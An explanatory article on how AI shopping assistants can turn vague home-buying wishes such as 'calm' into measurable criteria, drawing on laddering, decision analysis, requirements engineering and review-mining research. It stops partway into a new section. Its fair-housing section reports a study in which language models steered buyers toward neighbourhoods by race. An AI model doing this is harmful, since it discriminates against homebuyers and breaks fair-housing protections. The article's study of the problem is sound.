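# Turning Felt Wishes into Checkable Criteria When an Assistant Searches for a Major Purchase

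## What buyers ask for and what a search can check

An AI shopping assistant is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, searches listings, catalogues or web pages, and returns options. Most run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A *delegated search* is one that an assistant carries out for someone, whether it ends in a shortlist, a recommendation or a purchase. People now delegate searches for homes and cars as well as headphones. They often describe what they want by how it should feel, but the listings record prices, sizes and dates.

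The following request, invented for illustration, comes from a couple looking for a house:

> Find us a place that feels calm and full of light, close enough to town, up to $600,000.

An estate agent would know roughly what the couple mean, but a database search can test only one part of their request as it stands, the price. Every listing has an asking price, so a program can discard those above $600,000. "Up to $600,000" is therefore a *checkable criterion*, a condition that two people, or a program, could test on an item and get the same answer. A house listed at $590,000 may still sell for more, and the couple haven't said whether the figure has to cover fees and repairs. Once they settle those points, everyone will agree on whether a given house passes.

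An assistant has to define "close enough to town" before it can search for it. Distance is easy to measure, but "town" could mean the railway station, the main street or the office where one of them works, and "close enough" could mean a fifteen-minute walk or half an hour's drive at rush hour. Two sensible definitions can produce shortlists with hardly a house in common. The couple's message is therefore an *underspecified request*, because it leaves out information that the right result depends on. They also haven't said how many bedrooms they want, whether a flat would do, or how soon they need to move. If the assistant fills such a gap badly, the mistake is hard to see. The couple would notice that a house was dark when they visited it, but they wouldn't hear about a bright one that the assistant had excluded because it defined "town" poorly.

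"Calm" and "full of light" are *felt wishes*, preferences that a buyer states as a feeling or impression, without a measure. Listings databases have no field for calm. Traffic noise and window area are related to these wishes, but the couple didn't ask for either, and a silent lane that one of them finds calm may seem bleak to the other.

Buyers also hold to some conditions more firmly than others. A *hard constraint* is a condition an item must meet for the buyer to consider it. A *soft preference* makes an item better or worse, but the buyer will trade it against other things. If the couple's lender will not go above $600,000, the price is a hard constraint. If they would accept a dimmer house to get a better garden, light is a soft preference.

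Buyers' hard requirements are not always the checkable ones, and their felt wishes are not always soft. Real Estate News' *Homebuyers share their biggest deal-breakers* (2024) describes a survey by the home-design site Apartment Therapy in which 68% of buyers looked for natural light and a busy street was among the deal-breakers. Every recent buyer in the survey claimed to have held firm on every deal-breaker. That figure may be overstated, because anyone who has just bought a house on a busy street has a good reason to stop calling it a deal-breaker. Recent buyers were readier to admit bending on money, and only a little over two thirds stayed within their budget. *Realtor.com® Launches RealAssist™ AI* (2026), which announces a home-search assistant from one of the large US listings sites, includes a sample prompt from a buyer who had given a budget of $600,000 and now thinks $650,000 is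 possible. An assistant therefore cannot tell from the wording of the couple's request which criteria they will relax, and they might raise their budget but still insist on calm.

### Why a house is harder than a lamp

Suppose the same couple ask for a bedside lamp that "feels cosy", under $60. Cosy is no easier to check than calm, and the assistant may well guess wrong. If it does, the couple can return the lamp or put it in the spare room, and they have lost a few dollars and an afternoon. They have owned lamps before and know which ones they came to dislike. If only one of them likes the new lamp, it can go on that person's side of the bed.

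A house offers none of these comforts. It is expensive, and Realtor.com's marketing chief calls a home one of the biggest financial decisions most people will ever make. A listings site has an interest in saying so, but the claim is true. The purchase is also hard to reverse. If commissions, taxes and moving costs came to, for illustration, 6% of the price, undoing a $600,000 purchase would cost $36,000, plus any loss from a fall in the market. The couple would then have to search again, and the average search in the Apartment Therapy survey took seven and a half months.

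Buyers also get little practice, because most people buy only a few homes, years apart. By the second purchase they may have children, a different job or a bad knee, so what they learned the first time may no longer apply. Recent buyers in the survey had toured ten homes on average, and those visits are probably most of the practice a buyer gets at matching a listing to a feeling.

Finally, the request uses the word "us". Two people, and perhaps others who had no part in writing the message, have to live in the result. They may not mean the same thing by "calm", and the assistant usually hears only from the person typing.

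A purchase is high-stakes here to the degree that it is expensive, hard to reverse, rare and shared. A car that "feels solid" falls between the lamp and the house because it is expensive and loses value on resale, but most owners will buy another within some years and can apply what they learned. The higher the stakes, the more effort a request deserves. Ten minutes is too long to spend settling what "cosy" means for a lamp, but it is reasonable in a seven-month search if it helps.

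### How assistants handle such requests now

OpenAI released a ChatGPT feature called shopping research in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), the user describes a product and then answers *clarifying questions* about details the request left out, here the budget, who the item is for and which features matter. ChatGPT searches the web and shows products as it finds them, and the user can mark each one "Not interested" or "More like this". After a few minutes it produces a buyer's guide with the top products, their differences and the trade-offs. The feature ran on a small version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained further on shopping tasks.

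OpenAI tested the feature on difficult requests with many constraints and measured product accuracy, the percentage of products in a response that meet the user's requirements for price, colour, material and the like. Shopping research scored 52%, against 37% for ordinary ChatGPT search, according to DesignRush's *ChatGPT Shopping Research*. Nearly half of the products that shopping research recommended therefore failed the user's requirements. The requirements OpenAI lists can all be checked. A grader can look up a product's colour but not whether it feels calm, so the test doesn't cover felt wishes, and even a perfect score would not answer the couple's main question.

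Those figures are also a year old, and the product has changed a good deal since. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) announced visual browsing and side-by-side comparison in March, and said that merchants would handle checkout while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. ChatGPT moved to GPT-6 in October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, and can now build interactive comparisons inside an answer. By the end of that month, OpenAI's help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, no longer mentioned shopping research by name and treated product search as part of ordinary ChatGPT. The page warns that the model can misinterpret what the user intends. In its example, ChatGPT leaves clown costumes out of a search for a dog costume because the user once mentioned disliking clowns, though the user might have been open to one.

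The questions have survived these changes in a different form. In *The Form Before the Answer*, Ptacek analysed 7,313 ChatGPT answers to 765 buying prompts from Germany, the UK and the US, all collected on 20 and 21 October 2026. Ptacek runs Rankscale, which sells brands a service for tracking how they appear in AI answers, and the data come from that service. A short questionnaire accompanied 79.4% of the answers, but only 57.9% of those about real estate. The questionnaires averaged 4.4 questions, and 87.1% of them asked about budget. ChatGPT had already ticked an answer to every question in 86.5% of them. A buyer who submits such a questionnaire unchanged tells the assistant nothing new, so each ticked answer becomes a *stated assumption*, a guess about the buyer's wishes that the assistant acts on and reports openly.

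Home-search sites have also built assistants. Redfin (2025), a US brokerage with a large listings site, launched conversational search that November, eleven days before OpenAI's shopping feature. Zillow (2026) opened its "AI mode" to a limited group of users in March. Realtor.com followed on 2 June with RealAssist, which runs on Google's Gemini models and also began as a limited test. Homes.com has a similar tool, and Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Puts Its AI Promises to the Test With New Conversational Tool* (2026) describes related efforts at ImmoScout24 and REA Group, which run property sites outside the US. Sin's *Realtor.com+ Unveils RealAssist AI for Agents to Power a More Intelligent Workspace* (2026) reports that by October Realtor.com had extended RealAssist to estate agents, for whom it sets up new clients and writes daily client notes.

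In all of these, buyers can type a sentence where they used to set filters. Zillow's sample prompts mostly cover things a program can look up or calculate, such as whether a home is affordable or closer to light rail. Realtor.com goes further with a prompt for "homes that feel like a private retreat" that have natural light and need no major repairs. This is very close to the couple's request. The company did not explain how RealAssist determines that a listing feels like a retreat.

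Sierra, which built Redfin's search tool, is more open about the difficulty in *How Redfin transformed real estate search with AI*. It lists "good natural light" among the "fuzzy concepts" that made the work hard, and says it dealt with them by learning from conversations with real buyers. By Sierra's count, people who use the tool view nearly twice as many listings as others and are 47% more likely to request a tour. However, buyers who chat with a search tool are probably keener to begin with, and neither number measures whether anyone ended up in a home that suited them.

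Redfin also coaches its users, which shows that buyers still have to do much of the translation themselves. Instead of "a cheap, quiet home in Detroit", Redfin recommends asking for a fixer-upper in a named neighbourhood, under $150,000, on a quiet street near a park, with no homeowners' association dues. Most of that is checkable, but "cheap" has become "fixer-upper", which the buyer never asked for, and "quiet", the hard word to check, is still there, now describing the street.

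Roughly half of the searches on Redfin's tool include something that its ordinary filters do not cover. Some of these requests are checkable conditions that have no filter, such as Redfin's own examples of a cap on association dues and a search radius. Felt wishes are also common. In one survey, 68.8% of the criteria people named for a home were subjective. Buyers also ask for features that sellers leave out of their listings. When a Redfin user asked for small-aperture architectural lighting, the tool warned that sellers sometimes don't list such things, then found a house that had it.

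### Four views of the assistant's job

People disagree about how much of a house hunt buyers want to hand over. Han (2026), in *Consumers use AI in homebuying, agents shift to advisor role*, reported surveys in which 53% of people would buy a home with no human involved, though only 25% felt very comfortable closing the deal alone. Jeremy Wacksman, the chief executive of Zillow, disagrees, saying, "Finding a home isn't a chore to hand off to a robot". Bishop (2026), in *Zillow CEO's reality check on AI agents*, pointed out that Zillow has a stake in the matter because it makes most of its money when shoppers on its site connect with partner estate agents and with its mortgage business. Wacksman could still be right, but many people are already typing requests like the couple's, and an assistant that receives one has to decide how to handle the word "calm".

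The assistant could ask the couple clarifying questions until "calm" and "close enough" mean something it can search for. It could infer what they probably mean from the request and whatever else it knows about them, then search and report its guesses as assumptions. It could help them form a preference, since people often work out what they want while choosing, which psychologists call preference construction. Or it could sort the listings by what can be checked and let the couple judge in person how each place feels.

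The choice between these views depends heavily on whether people who answer clarifying questions choose better, and on whether buyers notice and correct wrong assumptions when an assistant states them.

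## How a felt wish is broken into measures

Whichever of these views is right, someone has to work out what "calm" could mean before a search can use it. People in several trades did this kind of work long before AI assistants existed. Market researchers wanted to know why shoppers pick one snack over another, and engineers had clients who asked for a machine that was "easy to use". An assistant or a patient buyer can still use their methods.

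### Asking why it matters

The market researchers' method comes from means-end theory, set out by Jonathan Gutman in 1982, which holds that people buy a product as a means to some end they value. Hochschule Nordhausen, a German university, illustrates this with a trekking bike. The bike is light, so it rolls better, so the rider has less work to do and ends up feeling physically fit. Anyone can check the bike's weight with a pair of scales, but only the rider can judge whether they feel fit.

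*Laddering* is the interview technique for finding such chains. Reynolds and Gutman (1988) describe it in detail in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*. The interviewer first gets the person to notice a difference, for example by naming three products and asking how two are alike and unlike the third. The person says which side they prefer. The interviewer then asks, "Why is that important to you?", and repeats the question about each answer until the person arrives at a personal value. In a study of salty snacks, one woman began by saying she liked flavoured chips. She explained that they taste strong, so she eats fewer of them, doesn't get fat, keeps a better figure and thinks better of herself.

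People often can't readily say why they want something, so Reynolds and Gutman recommend asking them to imagine going without it. In one of their example interviews, a respondent who liked a wine cooler after work could only say that it was satisfying. When the interviewer asked what they would drink if there were no coolers, the respondent said light beer, but they would find it hard to stop drinking, fall asleep early, and miss the chance to talk to their spouse once the children were in bed.

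The same question works on the couple's request. They can answer "What would be wrong with a home that wasn't calm?" much more easily than "What do you mean by calm?" Suppose one of them is a nurse who works nights and sleeps until mid-afternoon, and a noisy home would leave her exhausted. Her husband grew up in a flat where the neighbours could see into the kitchen, and he never felt alone there. They both say "calm", but she wants quiet and he wants privacy, so a search that treats these as one wish will probably satisfy only one of them.

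Jensen notes in *The Laddering Technique* that laddering also works downwards. Once the couple know that calm matters to the nurse because she sleeps during the day, they can list the features that would let her sleep. A quiet street would work, but so might a bedroom at the back or very good windows. If they had gone straight from "calm" to "quiet street", they would have ruled out a house on a fairly busy road with a silent bedroom at the back.

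Reynolds and Gutman say a typical interview takes 60 to 75 minutes. About three quarters of the people they interviewed produced two or three ladders, and the rest could not get beyond one. Their aim was to help advertisers, so they combined the ladders of 50 or 60 people into a map of how buyers in a market think, where one made-up reason does little harm. But an assistant has answers from only one household, so if the nurse invents a reason just to answer the question, no other answers will dilute it. Some psychologists also think that explaining a feeling can distort it.

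### Choosing something to measure

Decision analysts, who help people make complicated choices methodically, call the wishes at the top of a ladder objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, describe an objective as something a person wants to achieve by deciding, such as seeing a new part of the country on a summer holiday. The usual advice, according to *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* (2006), is to begin with what the person cares about and split it into parts until each part can be quantified. Many people have to work the other way round, because they get a list of attributes before they have thought about their objectives. The filters on a property site, for example, list bedrooms, floor area and year built, and the couple have to guess which of these has anything to do with calm.

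An attribute here is a scale for measuring how well an option meets an objective. A *natural attribute* is one that people already use and understand, such as price in dollars or a commute in minutes. A *constructed attribute* is a scale that someone makes up for the purpose. The couple could score privacy from 1, where strangers can see into the main rooms, to 5, where nobody can see in. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) defines a *proxy attribute* as an indirect measure of what the decision is ultimately for. A plainer name is *stand-in measure*. Street noise, for example, is a stand-in measure for calm.

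Most of what a program can look up about a felt wish is a stand-in. A constructed scale gets closer to the wish, but somebody has to look at every house and score it. Stand-ins are also hard to weigh. To put a dollar value on ten fewer decibels, the nurse has to guess how noise affects her sleep and how much the extra sleep matters to her.

The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Robin Gregory proposed in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) that a good attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Average street noise in decibels does better on some of these tests than others. It is unambiguous once the couple say which hours to average over, and it is operational, meaning that someone can obtain the figure, because public noise maps exist. It is not very comprehensive, since a map of traffic noise leaves out dogs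 and the neighbour's drum kit. It is not direct, because the nurse cares about staying asleep, and a street with a low average can still have a motorbike that starts up every day at noon. It is also hard to understand, because few buyers could say whether 55 decibels is loud.

### Writing a test that someone else could run

Engineers face the same problem when a client asks for something vague and a contractor has to deliver it. Robertson and Robertson (2012), in *Mastering the Requirements Process*, use the example of a rope. Nobody can test whether a rope is "of a suitable size" until someone specifies measurements, such as 2 centimetres thick and 2 metres long. They call such a test a *fit criterion*. It makes a requirement checkable but doesn't guarantee that the requirement is right. If the client needed the rope to reach the bottom of a well, a 2-metre rope could pass the test and still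 be too short.

The Robertsons' Volere method guards against this by recording more than the test. *Atomic Requirements* (2009) describes a card for each requirement, with a one-sentence description, the reason the requirement matters, the person who asked for it and the fit criterion. The card also has two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how much good meeting the requirement would do and one for how much damage missing it would do. In the paper's example, a library system must show which books a borrower has failed to return. The chief librarian gives this requirement 5 on both because there would be no point in building the product without it.

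For house hunters, the two ratings help separate hard constraints from soft preferences. A couple might be delighted by a garden studio but content without one, so it scores high for satisfaction and low for damage. Dry walls score low for satisfaction and high for damage, because buyers take them for granted but a damp house could be a disaster. An item with a damage rating of 5 is probably a hard constraint.

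Tom Gilb, another writer on engineering requirements, splits the test itself into a scale (the unit), a meter (the procedure for taking the measurement) and a target (the level to reach). "Under 60 decibels" has a scale and a target but no meter, so an agent with a phone app and a buyer with a noise map could disagree about the same house. It also helps to write down two levels, the minimum acceptable and the goal. *Natural Language Processing in-and-for Design Research* (Siddharth, Blessing and Luo, 2021) reproduces a specification for a cargo loader that has to move at 5 mph or more, with a goal of 7. A loader that moves at 6 mph is acceptable, and the goal makes clear that faster is better.

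### Starting from ratings instead of reasons

All these methods need people who can explain themselves. Kansei engineering, which Mitsuo Nagamachi began to develop in Japan in the 1970s, relies less on that ability. *Kansei* means roughly the feeling or impression that a thing gives. The researcher collects words for the feeling, assembles samples of the product that differ in their features, and has people rate every sample on every word. A statistical method called regression then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the ratings. Mazda used the approach on its MX-5 sports car. The designers wanted driver and car to feel like one unit, and they split that into narrower feelings such as tightness and directness before deciding on the physical details.

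An invented example shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose 40 people rate photographs of 30 living rooms from 1 (restless) to 5 (calm), and the regression gives this formula:

> calm rating = 3.0 + 0.8 if the window looks onto greenery + 0.5 if there is built-in storage − 0.4 for each door into the room

The predicted calmness rating for a room with greenery, storage and two doors is 3.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 3.5. With only one door, it rises to 3.9. The raters didn't have to say why a room felt calm, and some might have denied that doors affected how calm it felt.

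The result is an average, though, which suits a car maker with thousands of customers better than it suits a couple. If half the raters give a silent lane 5 and the other half find it bleak and give it 1, the average is 3, a rating neither group gave. The formula also shows only which features occur alongside calm in the photographs. Homes with storage may look calm because tidy people buy them, in which case adding a cupboard won't help. An assistant could avoid the first problem by asking the nurse and her husband to rate twenty photographs each, but so few ratings would give a much less reliable estimate. Search systems now also score words like "calm" automatically from text and pictures.

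### Working through "calm"

The couple can now write criteria. The laddering questions gave them two meanings, little street noise and not being overlooked, and the nurse mentioned a third while answering. In their present flat everyone has to cross the living room to get anywhere, and she would like a layout with less coming and going and less clutter. The figures that follow are illustrative.

They need a threshold for noise but don't know how loud a given decibel level is. So they look up three places they know on a public map of transport noise, such as the one the US Department of Transportation publishes. Their current flat, where noise keeps the nurse awake, is at 64 decibels. A friend's house where she has slept well is at 57, and her parents' house is at 50. Her limit must be between 57 and 64, so they start with 60. An assistant picking a round number might have chosen 55, which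 would have excluded a house with the same noise level as the friend's.

Next they give each meaning two Volere ratings, one for how satisfied they would be if it were met and one for how much damage it would do if it weren't. Quiet gets 3 for satisfaction and 5 for damage, because the nurse can't do her job without sleep. Privacy gets 4 and 3, since the husband would love it but could live with blinds. The layout gets 2 and 2.

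| Meaning of "calm" | Measure | Threshold | Data source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little street noise | Average daytime noise on the bedroom side of the house | 60 decibels at most, ideally 50 | Noise map, then a reading on a weekday visit | Hard constraint |
| Not overlooked | Distance from the kitchen and living-room windows to the nearest facing window | 20 metres or more | Aerial images and building outlines, then a look from inside | Soft preference |
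| Uncluttered layout | Number of rooms that people must cross to reach another room | None | Floor plan | Soft preference |

An assistant can do the first pass without visiting the houses, but some information will be missing. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) used New York rental records in which 39% of listings lacked floor area, a far more ordinary detail than the distance to a neighbour's window. If a house has no floor plan, the assistant should mark its layout as unknown rather than failed and keep it in the search. Otherwise the couple will lose good houses because sellers left out details.

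Lo's experiment is also relevant to who should do the sorting, because the models it tested were much better at obeying stated limits than at finding the best of the remaining listings. Lo wrote 150 imaginary renters' requests, each with limits on rent, bedrooms and commute, and gave three recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic a pool of 120 real listings for each request. Only 1.8% of the recommendations broke a stated limit, compared with an expected 66.6% for random picks. But for 39% of the recommendations, the pool held another listing that was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms. Even when the renter said that rent mattered most, the recommended homes cost $606 a month more than the five cheapest that qualified. A renter who cares about light might sensibly take one of the more expensive homes, so the 39% slightly overstates the harm, but this doesn't justify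 recommending them to a renter who has put rent first.

The models did worse with longer lists. Their answers included the cheapest qualifying listing 93.7% of the time when there were ten to choose from, and 53.5% of the time when there were eighty. This suggests using a language model to turn the couple's "calm" into the table above, and then an ordinary program to apply the limits and sort the houses.

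A house can pass all three rows of the table and still not feel calm. The table has no row for birdsong, the proportions of the rooms, or the way a hallway can remind someone of a grandparent's house. Some of these things can be measured, but it would be silly to do so in advance for every listing, and others depend on who is visiting. The couple can each score every house they visit from 1 to 5 for calm before they discuss it. The table is wrong if houses that do well in it keep getting low scores for calm.

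### How a stand-in goes wrong

The most common failure is that the measure stops matching the wish. If the assistant keeps "average noise" but forgets "so that the nurse can sleep in the day", it will favour a street that is silent at night but has a school playground behind it. The reason field on the Volere card is meant to prevent this, and an assistant should keep the reason with the measure throughout the search.

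Thresholds cause a different kind of harm because they can exclude a house over a small difference. A house at 61 decibels sounds no noisier than one at 60, and the map behind the figure is a model with its own errors. If 200 houses fit the budget and each of five independent criteria lets through 60% of them, only about 16 remain. If two of the criteria are hard constraints and the other three are soft preferences that only affect the order, 72 remain. As with a badly chosen definition of "town", the couple would never hear about the excluded houses.

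Assistants should therefore use few hard constraints, set them a little loose, and show the near misses with the reason each one missed. This gives buyers a longer list to read, which some came to an assistant precisely to avoid, but the extra reading seems worthwhile for a $600,000 purchase.

Some stand-ins can also discriminate. An assistant might use the share of households with children as a measure of calm, because it notices that streets with few children are quieter. The data are easy to get and the measure might work, but it would sort homes by whether the neighbours have children, and US housing law protects families with children.

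### "A safe, good neighbourhood"

The legal problem is more serious if the couple add that they want "a safe, good neighbourhood". Crime rates and school ratings are the obvious measures of this. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bars housing discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability and familial status, including the practice called *steering*. The US Supreme Court has defined racial steering as directing buyers who want equivalent properties to different areas according to their race. Federal regulations also give as examples telling a buyer that they wouldn't be comfortable among a community's residents because of race, or failing to mention an area's attractions for the same reason.

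Crime and school figures can correlate with race. Many American cities are still segregated, partly because lenders once refused mortgages in Black districts. School test scores tend to follow parents' incomes, and incomes differ by race for some of the same historical reasons. Recorded crime depends partly on where the police patrol and who reports crimes. An assistant that insists on a school rating of 8 or more could therefore exclude most of a city's majority-Black districts even if nobody mentioned race. The correlation will be stronger in some cities than in others.

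A language model can also steer buyers without figures, by applying an assumption about what "good" means for a particular buyer. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, asked seven models to recommend ZIP codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York to buyers described as Black, Hispanic or White, or with no race given. Even with no other information about the buyer, some models favoured areas where the buyer's own group was more common. Adding preferences typically increased the number of models that did so. When buyers in Chicago had the same family wishes, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent Black buyers to majority-Black areas on the South Side, which often scored low on an index of income, employment and similar measures. They sent the other buyers mainly to the North Side.

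The wording of the wish seems to matter. The prompts for families and young buyers included words such as "safety" and "community", whereas a prompt about budget and distance tended to produce no steering outside Houston. This is only weak evidence that vague words leave a model more room to apply a stereotype, because the prompts also differed in the buyer's stage of life. The models are now old, and the researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), which campaigns and sues on these issues.

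Lo, using newer models, found almost no such effect. Of 48 planned comparisons between renters with different identity cues, 47 showed no effect, and neither did another 105 comparisons of the neighbourhoods recommended. But Lo's models ranked a fixed list against limits on rent, bedrooms and commute, while Samad and colleagues' models had to choose areas from memory, without internet access. Newer models may steer less, or a fixed list with checkable limits may leave little room for steering. To find out, someone would have to run the vague requests on current models.

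The American property site Realtor.com removed all its crime data in late 2021, Redfin argued that no property site should show such data, and Trulia removed its own soon afterwards. The federal government now objects to this caution. In April, Trainor (2026), the assistant secretary for fair housing at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), told the industry that discussing crime or school quality does not in itself break the law. On Trainor's reading, steering requires an intention to treat people differently by race, so a broker who points every customer towards low-crime areas with good schools is treating them equally. Trainor also argued that withholding the data leaves families less able to choose well.

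The National Association of Realtors, the main trade body for US agents, agreed that buyers should have accurate data on crime and schools. It advised agents to give every client the same kind of information and leave out their own opinions, because courts have sometimes treated racially coded remarks about crime and schools as evidence of discriminatory intent. The association has also corrected an earlier article that claimed the law forbids agents to discuss these subjects at all, according to BAM's *HUD Says NAR's 'Misguided Advice' on Crime and School Data Leaves Homebuyers*. *Our Response to HUD's Fair Housing Letter on School and Crime Information* (Urbance, 2026) tells agents in Illinois that HUD's letter effectively changes nothing about how they should talk to clients.

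The harder legal question is whether a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its results, which lawyers call *disparate impact*. This matters for software because it can produce lopsided shortlists without anyone intending it. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring such claims under the Fair Housing Act, according to NLIHC, a coalition that campaigns for low-income housing. In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its own disparate-impact rules and leaving the matter to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) issued a supplementary notice proposing a similar change for organisations that receive its funding. Both were still proposals at that point, and neither could undo the Supreme Court's decision.

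HUD has withdrawn much of the older federal guidance, however. Its *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) lists eight withdrawn documents, including its 2024 guidance on housing advertisements on digital platforms. Williams (2026), in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents*, reported that HUD withdrew another 13 in July, most of them also about fair housing. The Act and the steering regulations that Trainor quotes remain in force. People who believe they have suffered discrimination can still sue within two years, whatever HUD decides to enforce. States can act too, and NFHA (2026) reported that fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including those in housing. A company that builds a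 home-search assistant would be unwise to treat Trainor's letter as permission to use any score it likes.

The assistant can handle the request better by laddering, which here means asking the couple what worries them when they write "safe". The nurse may be thinking of the walk from the station after a late shift, so street lighting and the length of the walk would be closer to her worry than a district's crime rate. Her husband may be thinking of fast traffic outside the front door, which the assistant can check using speed limits and crash records. "Good" might mean a school, a park or somewhere that will be easy to sell. These measures are more direct in Keeney and Gregory's sense, and they leave less for the assistant to fill in from its assumptions about who lives where.

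Asking the model to infer a buyer's priorities by itself is not dependable. When Samad and colleagues told models to do this before recommending anything, steering often weakened for Black buyers, but results were mixed for White buyers. For Hispanic buyers, steering sometimes disappeared and sometimes reversed.

Some worries will still lead to crime or school figures. Parents may want test scores, and someone who has had two burglaries may want burglary counts. Trainor has a point here, because buyers who can't get the figures will still judge areas, perhaps by how the people on the street look. The assistant can give the figures in the same form to anyone who asks and let the buyer decide what is acceptable. It shouldn't add a crime or school threshold that nobody requested, or combine the figures into a score for "good", since that would be the assistant's own opinion of the neighbourhood.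 Its makers can also borrow the paired test that fair housing groups use on agents, sending the same request twice with only the buyer's apparent race changed and comparing the shortlists.

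## How search systems score subjective words against a catalogue

The couple now have a measure for street noise, and an assistant can look it up for every house on the market. "Full of light" has no ready figure, but a search system still has to rank thousands of houses by it. Researchers developed the main methods for doing this on hotels and films, which, unlike most houses, have large numbers of reviews from people who have tried them.

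### Turning reviews into something a database can query

In *Subjective Databases*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2019) first measured how often people use subjective criteria to choose. They asked 30 online workers about each of seven kinds of choice. Each worker listed the seven criteria, other than cost, that would matter most to them, and the researchers judged which were subjective.

| Choice | Subjective criteria | Examples |
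|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 82.6% | weather, safety, culture, nightlife |
| College | 77.4% | dorm quality, faculty, diversity |
| Hotel | 69.0% | cleanliness, food, comfort |
| Home | 68.8% | space, good schools, quiet, safety |
| Career | 65.8% | work-life balance, colleagues, culture |
| Restaurant | 64.3% | food, ambience, variety, service |
| Car | 56.0% | comfort, safety, reliability |

The researchers counted cautiously, treating "wifi" as objective, for example, because it might only mean that a hotel has it. Even so, the shares probably overstate the difficulty, because the question left out cost, which is easy to check and most buyers would have named. Floor area and test scores are also obvious stand-ins for "space" and "good schools".

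To make such criteria searchable, Li and colleagues built a database called OpineDB. It first pulls pairs of a thing and an opinion from reviews, such as "room" and "very clean", and files each pair under an attribute, here room cleanliness. For each attribute, a designer picks a few *markers*, phrases that stand for the main things people say about it, such as "very clean", "average", "dirty" and "very dirty". OpineDB then assigns every phrase to the nearest marker and counts the phrases at each one. A hotel might have 20 phrases at "very clean", 70 at "average", 30 at "dirty" and 10 at "very dirty", and a database can search those counts in a way it can't search the text of reviews.

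Some attributes don't form a scale. Booking.com reviewers described quietness with phrases such as "peaceful", "traffic noise" and "constant noise", so the designer can use unordered markers. This would suit the nurse, who may sleep through distant traffic but not a neighbour's television.

People also search in words that the designer didn't choose as markers. OpineDB matches "really clean rooms" to the marker "very clean" because the two phrases appear in similar contexts. No marker resembles "romantic getaway", so OpineDB looks through positive reviews that use the phrase, finds that they often praise the service or the bathrooms, and searches for hotels with exceptional service or luxurious bathrooms. If that fails, it falls back on a keyword search of the reviews.

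A statistical model then turns each hotel's counts into a degree of truth between 0 and 1 for each condition, and OpineDB multiplies the degrees together. Li and colleagues chose this over cut-offs, which, like the couple's noise limit, can exclude an item that narrowly misses. But multiplying gives every condition the same importance. A house that scores 0.9 for quiet and 0.1 for an uncluttered layout gets 0.09, so it ranks below a house that scores 0.4 on both and gets 0.16, even though the nurse couldn't sleep in the second house. The formula would have to include her damage ratings as weights.

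In tests on Booking.com hotels and Toronto restaurants, OpineDB usually did somewhat better than the alternatives. For London hotels under $300 and queries with seven subjective conditions, it achieved 84% of the best possible score, compared with 76% for keyword search and 78% for sorting by the best pair of Booking.com's own ratings. For Japanese restaurants and queries with two conditions, the best pair of Yelp's filters scored 80% to OpineDB's 78%, though the researchers picked that pair in hindsight. People judged whether a hotel met a condition mostly by looking at OpineDB's own counts. The researchers checked 40 of these judgments against the reviews and found 38 well supported, but the test still measures how well OpineDB ranks hotels by its own summaries more than how well its rankings reflect what guests experienced.

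The hotels had about 345 reviews each. A family house for sale usually has none, so the method suits rental buildings and cars better than the couple's search.

### Why comparisons work better than tags

Many sites handle subjective words with tags, which either apply to an item or don't. Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou (2021) explained why this works badly in *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation*. If two films are both tagged "violent", the tag can't help someone who wants the less violent one. A missing tag may mean the film is gentle or that nobody tagged it. Tagging sites also tend to show people the tags others have used, which encourages them to use the same words and hides differences in what they mean.

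The researchers proposed the term *soft attribute* for a property that one item can sensibly have more of than another, but that is not a verifiable fact everyone can agree on. They took 60 such attributes from recorded conversations about films and asked raters to compare films rather than tag them. Each rater first marked which of 300 popular films they had seen. For each attribute, such as "violent", the rater then got one of those films as an anchor and sorted about ten others as less violent than the anchor, about the same, or more violent. The researchers avoided anchors that were likely to be extreme, because nearly every film is less violent than the most violent one and the sorting would reveal little. This produced almost 250,000 comparisons between pairs of films.

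To measure how far people agree about a word, they took each pair of films that more than one person had compared and worked out what share of the raters put the first film higher (*more*), lower (*less*) or level (*same*):

> agreement = more × (more + same) + less × (less + same) + same

Averaged over pairs, agreement was 0.962 for "scary", 0.949 for "funny", 0.885 for "romantic", 0.808 for "original" and 0.766 for "overrated". These scores overstate agreement because the formula counts a rater who sees no difference as agreeing with everyone, and gives two raters who flatly disagree a score of 0.5 instead of zero (*more* and *less* are both 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5). Most pairs had only two raters, so random choices between *more* and *less* would average about 0.75. On the formula as printed, then, people agree about "scary" in all but roughly one pair in thirteen, but agree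 about "overrated" barely more often than chance. Among words for homes, "quiet" is probably more like "scary" and "charming" more like "overrated", but the study covers only films.

Balog and colleagues tested ranking methods against these comparisons. They scored each method by subtracting the pairs it ordered wrongly from the pairs it ordered correctly and dividing by the total, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect order gives 1. Pairs that a rater had placed on opposite sides of the anchor count double. A plain keyword search of reviews scored 0.800 when it only had to separate tagged films from untagged ones. Against people's own orderings, the same search scored 0.110, or about 56% of pairs correct. A model trained on other raters' comparisons reached 0.485, or about 74%, and did nearly as well with only about 20 raters per word. A property site that checks its "quiet" filter against listings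 tagged "quiet" could therefore greatly overestimate how well the filter matches buyers' own judgments.

### A direction for each word

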